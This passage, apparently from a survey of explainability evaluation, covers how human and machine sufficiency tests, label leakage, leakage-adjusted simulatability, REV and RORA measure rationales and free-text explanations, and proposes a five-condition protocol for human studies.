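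Carton and colleagues examined six datasets and found that human rationales often had low machine sufficiency. In five of the datasets, the rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate of four classifiers, than for at least one of the two simplest. RoBERTa may use more of the surrounding text, or it may handle isolated fragments badly because it was trained on complete texts.

They trained RoBERTa again on the rationales alone to separate these explanations. Its accuracy on rationales improved in four of the six datasets, by a large margin for the sentence pairs in E-SNLI. Unfamiliar input was therefore part of the problem. But retraining shows only what a new model can learn from the rationales, and if a machine selected them, the new model may learn the selection pattern, as the image networks seem to have done.

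A model's confidence can also drop without its predictions getting worse. On MultiRC, the original RoBERTa scored 0.85 for sufficiency with human rationales, yet it got more labels right from the rationales than from the full passages.

In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens rename machine sufficiency "contextual impact" because they think it reflects how the hidden words affect the prediction. They calculate it from the probability of the reference label, even when the model predicted a different one. Across six datasets with human-marked rationales, hiding the words outside the rationale usually lowered the confidence of the language model BERT but raised that of the newer ModernBERT. The difference must come from the models, since the rationales were the same.

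They found that predictions were generally more accurate for the tenth of texts with the largest drops in confidence than for the tenth with the smallest, although ModernBERT hardly showed this pattern. They had expected a small drop to indicate an informative rationale, and therefore a correct prediction.

Part of this result follows from the formula. With two labels, the reference label's probability can drop by more than 0.5 only if it was above 0.5 with the full text, so the model was right, and it can rise by more than 0.5 only if it was below 0.5, so the model was wrong. The result is therefore weaker evidence about rationales than it seems, but it supports the advice to report both probabilities as well as their difference.

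### The reply from the test's defenders

Jain and colleagues treated plausibility as "a secondary aim" and didn't offer human accuracy as evidence about how their model works. For faithfulness, they relied on the design of FRESH, in which the final classifier receives only the extract. They also wrote that faithfulness and plausibility don't necessarily go together. A low-cost test of what people can learn from a rationale is useful even if it doesn't show how the model chose its label.

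This is a good answer to the charge that the test measures the wrong thing, but the guarantee applies only to the final classifier. FRESH chooses the extract with importance scores from an earlier classifier, and Jain and colleagues say these scores don't have to be faithful to that classifier. It may have based its label on "Iran" even though "disappointed" scored higher. The guarantee also doesn't cover any other classifier that someone wants to explain with the same extract.

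Jacovi and Goldberg have a more basic objection to plausibility as a goal: people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, but a system built to be plausible is designed to persuade them that the decision was right, even when it was wrong. Researchers run a similar risk if they use human accuracy to tune an extraction method. In the example with the 100 mixed reviews, they would have selected the method that always showed one side. It is safer to test faithfulness separately, then use human accuracy to compare the methods that pass.

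In the following table, human sufficiency is high if readers predict the model's label much better from the rationale than from random text. Machine sufficiency is high if the model's prediction stays the same when it is given only the rationale, but changes when it is given an empty text.

| | Machine sufficiency high | Machine sufficiency low |
|---|---|---|
| Human sufficiency high | People and the model can both get the label from this text. To find out whether the model relied on it, change the rationale in the full text and see whether the label changes. | The text helps people do the task, but there is no evidence that it explains the prediction. The model may have used other words or may handle fragments badly. |
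| Human sufficiency low | The text is enough for the model but not for these readers. Look for a code, overconfidence on fragments or a need for expert knowledge. | The rationale has failed for both. Try a longer one, and check that people and the model can do the task with the full text. |

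## Testing free-text explanations

A free-text explanation can simply state the label, whereas an extraction method has to find words in the input that point to it. For example, "The review is negative" would score 100% in a human sufficiency test because every reader could name the label from it, but it doesn't explain why the review is negative.

That is label leakage, and researchers can't detect it from the score alone. The explanation "A race track is not usually in someone's yard" also lets many readers guess the label, "contradiction", but it does so by giving a reason. Researchers hope for a high score with extracted text, but with written text a high score may be a sign of a problem, and they need further test conditions to find out.

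### How much written explanations give away

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, had crowd workers explain why one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The explanations had to make sense without the two sentences. A network trained to predict the label from the explanation alone was right for 96.83% of the test items, while the same kind of network given only the two sentences was right for 84.01%. The explanations made the task easier because the workers knew the label when they wrote them.

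Some good explanations don't reveal the label. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". A reader who saw only the explanation couldn't tell which label it supports, but Camburu and colleagues found that such cases were rare in their dataset.

Some of the label leakage comes from how the explanations are worded. Many workers had filled in a template such as "Just because ... doesn't mean ...", which fits only the neutral label. Camburu and colleagues replaced the 11% of explanations that were closest to a template, but milder patterns remained.

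Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, tested whether a model's labels depended on the content of explanations or only on their wording. Their system writes three explanations for each sentence pair, one supporting each label, and a second network scores them to choose the label. For the test, they replaced each explanation with a random one from another pair that supported the same label. The accuracy of one version fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. After they had also trained the network on mismatched explanations, the swap cut accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%, close to guessing. Researchers can use the same swap with human readers.

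An explanation can be good even if it makes the label easy to predict. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a simulator can predict the label from about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI and 85% of those in CoS-E, a dataset of common-sense questions. They conclude that researchers should measure what else an explanation contributes.

### People who predicted the label

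Networks made all of those predictions. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) has the closest human counterpart. It showed people the explanation and the answer options for 100 common-sense questions, but not the questions themselves. For example, they could guess "mexico" rather than "diner" or "canteen" from the explanation "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country". They could also choose "cannot tell". The majority vote of three people was correct for 43% of the explanations from CoS-E and 78% of those from ECQA, a later dataset with more careful explanations.

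The 43% is about half the simulator's 85% for CoS-E. The two figures come from different versions of the dataset, and the simulator was trained on thousands of explanations and had no "cannot tell" option. A leakage rate therefore depends on the readers and their instructions.

In the same study, people also judged directly whether each explanation leaked the answer. They said that 43% of CoS-E explanations and 83% of ECQA explanations did, which is close to the totals from the guessing task. But agreement between annotators was only 0.30 for CoS-E and 0.26 for ECQA, compared with 0.73 in the guessing task, so guessing is the better way to detect leakage. People also found useful background knowledge more often in ECQA, the dataset with more leakage (86% of explanations, compared with 30% for CoS-E).

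Fact-checking is a harder case. *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) used claims from the website PolitiFact, whose fact-checkers end each report with a short justification of their verdict. The dataset leaves out sentences that contain the verdict or similar words. Annotators saw a claim with one explanation and judged the claim true or false, or said they had too little information. The explanation was either the fact-checkers' justification or four sentences that a program extracted from the report.

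| Explanation | Both annotators right | Both lacked information | Both wrong | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human justification | 40% | 6% | 6% | 47% |
| Extract, program trained to match human justifications | 24% | 25% | 11% | 40% |
| Extract, program also trained to predict the verdict | 30% | 19% | 9% | 43% |

Even with the human justifications, both annotators reached the right answer only 40% of the time. Removing the label words must have made the task harder, as must verdicts such as "half-true" and "barely-true". The published percentages are consistent with 80 extracts per program, which would put the second program ahead of the first by 24 extracts to 19. The study didn't test how well annotators could predict the verdict from the claim alone, so it doesn't show how much any of the explanations helped.

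*Generating Fluent Fact Checking Explanations with Unsupervised Post-Editing* (2021) describes a program that rewrites such extracts to make them easier to read. The thesis *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022) reports a test with 30 PolitiFact explanations of each kind. The first annotator gave the right label for 80% of the original extracts and 67% of the rewritten ones. The second was right for 56% of one kind and 44% of the other. On average, the annotators' accuracy differed by 24 points, about twice the difference between the two kinds of text, so two annotators are too few for this comparison.

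Kumar and Talukdar asked five annotators whether each explanation was correct. Hase and colleagues incorrectly describe this evaluation as a test of whether people can recover labels from explanations alone.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues proposed a score that combines three predictions of the model's label for each item: one from the explanation alone, one from the input alone, and one from both together.

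1. Flag the item as leaking if the prediction from the explanation alone is right. This flag covers any explanation that reveals the label, including one that gives a good reason for it.
2. Calculate the gain $d_i$ for each item. It is 1 if adding the explanation to the input turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if nothing changes.
3. Average the gains separately for the leaking and the non-leaking items, then take the mean of the two averages.

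$$\text{LAS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{leaking}} d_i + \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-leaking}} d_i\right)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of leaking and non-leaking items. The following example has 100 invented items.

| | Items | Right from input alone | Right from input and explanation | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 68 | 72 | +0.05 |
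| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 10 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 80 | 82 | +0.02 |

The plain gain is +0.02, so the explanations seem to help slightly. The adjusted score is (0.05 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.025. It is negative because the explanations do harm when they don't reveal the label, and the 20 non-leaking items count as much as the 80 leaking ones.

The equal weighting also makes the score unstable when one group is small. One more correct answer among the 20 non-leaking items would raise the adjusted score from −0.025 to zero. If every item leaks, the score is undefined because there is no second group to average. Researchers should therefore report both group averages and the number of items in each group.

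Hase and colleagues used a small language model, T5-Base, as the simulator. They trained it to predict the explained model's labels, randomly hiding either the input or the explanation so that it learned to predict from each alone. The next table shows their results in percentage points for common-sense questions and e-SNLI sentence pairs.

| Source of the explanations | Questions: accuracy with both | Questions: adjusted score | Sentence pairs: accuracy with both | Sentence pairs: adjusted score |
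|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1 | +14.7 | 98.4 | +4.3 |
| Model explains the label it has chosen | 92.3 | −1.3 | 99.97 | +4.3 |
| Model explains without knowing its label | 81.1 | −7.1 | 93.7 | −15.8 |
| Model explains first, then chooses a label | 82.2 | +3.8 | 93.9 | +0.6 |
| Model writes one explanation per label, then chooses | 88.5 | +10.3 | 99.8 | +6.7 |

On the questions, the simulator was most accurate with explanations that a model had written for the label it had chosen, but these explanations' adjusted score was slightly below zero. Much of that accuracy came from labels that were easy to infer from the explanation. The method in the last row came closest to the human explanations on the questions, and their 95% intervals overlap.

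### Whether the adjusted score holds for people

Three of the researchers then took the simulator's place for 600 items. They answered each item under three conditions, with a different researcher for each condition.

The simulator and the people agreed on whether an explanation leaked the label for 468 of the 600 items, or 78%. Most disagreements were leaks that the simulator had missed. People could predict the label from 87 of the 214 explanations it had classed as non-leaking.

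The simulator and people agreed less on whether an explanation helped than on leakage. The explanation helped the simulator on 159 items, but it helped people on only 50 of these. On most of the others, it did not change whether people answered correctly. The rank correlation between the simulator and people was 0.53 for leakage and 0.29 for the gain from the explanation, so the simulator is more useful for finding leaks than for measuring how much an explanation helps people.

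In a second check, crowd workers rated explanations on a five-point scale. Their ratings had little relation to the adjusted score. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could name the label from the explanation alone. Explanations that passed this test averaged 2.58 for the questions and 3.21 for the sentence pairs, compared with 2.44 and 3.02 for those that didn't. Support ratings can therefore reward leakage, which is another weakness of using them as a criterion.

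In a test with human readers, lucky guesses can also make an explanation count as leaking the label. With two labels, someone who learns nothing from the explanation will still guess right half the time. If several readers answer each item and can tick a box for "unsure", researchers can flag only the explanations that reveal the label.

### Information beyond a restatement

The adjusted score puts "the answer is the refrigerator" and a real reason for choosing the refrigerator in the same group if both reveal the answer. *REV* instead compares an explanation with a vacuous one, which combines the question and answer into a statement without adding anything. When the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

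The score for one item is

$$\text{REV} = \log g[r,b](y) - \log g'[b](y)$$

where $y$ is the label, $r$ the explanation and $b$ the vacuous one. The model $g'$ predicts the label from $b$, and $g$ predicts it from $r$ and $b$ together. This is a form of V-information, the information that a given predictor can use. A positive score means that the explanation supports the label and adds something to the restatement. A score near zero means that it adds nothing, and a negative score that it points away from the label.

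To compare REV with people's judgments, the researchers had crowd workers rate four kinds of explanation for 230 ECQA questions. Workers rated the dataset's own explanations highest, followed by those a model wrote for the reference label, those a model wrote after choosing its own label, and those it wrote before choosing. REV produced the same order, while the adjusted score and the plain gain in accuracy reversed the last two. Agreement on the order of four averages is limited evidence, and it doesn't show whether REV separates good explanations from bad ones on individual questions.

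REV also needs a baseline that leaves some doubt about the label. If $g'$ already gives the right label a probability of 95%, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.05 (with natural logarithms). This may partly explain why human explanations average 0.08 in e-SNLI, compared with 0.79 in ECQA. In e-SNLI, the vacuous text for a sentence pair states that one sentence implies or contradicts the other, which is the label itself. The researchers attribute the low scores to explanations that merely follow a template.

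In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to discount the words that leak the label. They first train a small model to predict the label from explanations alone, then use integrated gradients to find the words it relies on. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible label. The final evaluator is trained on all the rewritten versions, with a penalty for relying on whatever changes between them. If "The answer is True" becomes "The answer is False" in another version of the same item, the evaluator should learn to ignore the sentence.

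The score is the average improvement over a model that receives only the input:

$$\text{RORA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\log p_\Phi(y_i \mid x_i, r_i) - \log p_\Theta(y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

Here $p_\Phi$ is the evaluator's probability for the label $y_i$, given the input $x_i$ and the explanation $r_i$, and $p_\Theta$ is the input-only model's probability.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes/no questions from StrategyQA, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The relevant facts are that he is a person and that people can ride horses.

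| Explanation | RORA | REV | Leakage-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 |
| Relevant facts and a statement of the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 |
| Statement of the answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined |

RORA scores the facts about the same whether or not they come with a statement of the answer. REV scores the bare answer higher than the facts, and the adjusted score is higher for the restatement.

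For comparison with human judgment, crowd workers rated explanations that four language models had written for 229 of the questions. The scale ran from −1 (the explanation didn't support the answer) to 3 (it added a lot of new information).

| Writer | Crowd rating | RORA | REV | Plain gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.316 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.311 |
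| Llama-2-7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.121 |
| Flan-T5 large | 0.39 | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.071 |

Jiang and colleagues report that, on individual explanations, RORA's scores have a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. RORA is clearly better here, but a correlation of 0.36 leaves most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. RORA's ranking of the four writers is weaker evidence for it, because the plain gain in accuracy, which does not correct for leakage, ranks them in the same order.

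### Answers before and after reading

Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, directly measured how a language model's explanations affect people's answers. Crowd workers answered a question, read the model's explanation and answered again. Five people answered each question, and the study compared their majority answer with the reference label.

Joshi and colleagues call an explanation useful if a person answered incorrectly before seeing it and correctly afterwards. They call it not useful if the second answer was wrong. If both answers were right, they class it as "unsure", because the person may not have needed it.

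| Dataset | Useful | Unsure | Not useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 17.8% | 47.2% | 35.0% |
| OBQA (science questions) | 15.3% | 29.9% | 54.9% |

The low share of useful explanations doesn't show that people would have done better without them. On StrategyQA, 65% of second answers were right: 17.8% had been wrong at first, and 47.2% were right both times. The share of right first answers could be anywhere from 47% to 82%, because "not useful" combines people who were wrong both times with people whom the explanation misled. A table of all four combinations of first and second answers would give the exact share. Having another group answer twice without an explanation would show how often people correct themselves unaided.

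The choice of target, the correct answer or the model's label, matters here too. T5-Large was the most accurate of the three language models on StrategyQA, but 44% of its explanations were not useful, the largest share of the three. It was wrong on about a third of the questions, and some of its explanations for those wrong answers would have counted as successes if scored against the model's label.

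Joshi and colleagues also had people answer related questions while looking at the original explanation. Useful explanations helped, while "not useful" ones often lowered accuracy. Related questions are a good test of written explanations because people can't answer them just by copying the original answer from the explanation.

### Reasoning traces of recent models

Many language models now write a reasoning trace before their answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes how recent models put this trace between special markers, with the final answer after it. A researcher can easily remove that answer before a test, but the trace often states it too, sometimes long before the end. One solution is to show different readers the first quarter, half or three quarters of the trace and record at which cut-off they can predict the answer. This test also needs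 a comparison group that sees only the input, since some readers may predict the answer without the trace.

A correct prediction doesn't mean the trace is a sound argument. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that a correct final answer doesn't establish that the trace validly derives it. Readers may likewise name the right answer from a trace that contains an invalid step.

Some human studies of traces ask for ratings instead of predictions. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), participants saw some facts, a question, the model's answer and the trace, then rated statements about the reasoning on a five-point scale.

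Hong and Roth asked people and language-model judges for predictions on changed StrategyQA questions. People gained little from either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or explanations written after it. The judges gained about as much from one as from the other (14.9 and 15.6 points, respectively, for the stronger judge). Step-by-step reasoning therefore doesn't necessarily help prediction more than a short explanation written after the answer.

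### A protocol with five conditions

A test of free-text explanations needs five versions of every item, all scored against the model label:

- the explanation only
- the input only
- the input and the explanation
- the input and the explanation with the label words masked
- the input and a vacuous explanation, which restates the input with the model label and adds no reason

No reader should see more than one version of the same item. With 300 items, five versions of each, and one reader per version, the test requires 1,500 answers. The sample should include many items that the model labeled incorrectly.

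Masking should follow a written rule and be done before anyone sees the results. In a multiple-choice task, the rule should mask every answer option, not just the chosen one. For example, an ECQA explanation for why people wait in a reception area also includes the rejected options, which are a motel, a hotel, a chair and a hospital. If only the answer, "people", were masked, readers could find it by elimination.

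The order of sentences can leak the label as well, because ECQA explanations always begin with the correct option. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, a network trained on some of these explanations was right 93.9% of the time with the sentences in their original order and 76.7% with them shuffled. Shuffling is reasonable for a list of separate points but would ruin a step-by-step argument.

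The invented scores below show four typical patterns.

| What readers see | States the label | Gives reasons | Needs the input | Misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 99% | 88% | 54% | 35% |
| Input only | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Input and explanation | 98% | 93% | 86% | 55% |
| Input and masked explanation | 71% | 85% | 85% | 54% |
| Input and vacuous explanation | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

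The most informative comparison is between the masked explanation and the input alone. In the "States the label" column, masking removes almost all of the gain, so readers learned little from the explanation besides the label. In the "Gives reasons" column, 15 of the 23 points of gain remain after masking, and the other 8 depended on the label words.

Explanations like "A woman is a person" would typically produce the pattern in the "Needs the input" column. They are nearly useless by themselves but help once readers know the two sentences. A researcher who tested only the explanations would have rejected them. In the last column, the explanations lead readers to the wrong label even when those readers can check the input.

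The vacuous explanation scores higher than real reasons because it states the label, so an unmasked explanation shouldn't be expected to beat it. It shows how high readers can score without any reasons. Poché and colleagues use a dummy explanation, consisting only of the class name, for the same purpose with simulators. If readers score well below 100% with the vacuous explanation, they are probably giving their own opinion instead of predicting the model's answer, and the instructions need revision.

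Masked explanations can still leak the label through synonyms or typical phrasing. Kumar and Talukdar's swap, in which some readers get a masked explanation from a different item with the same model label, helps to detect this. If these readers still predict the label much better than with the input alone, the wording reveals the label, and part of the masked explanation's gain is also leakage.
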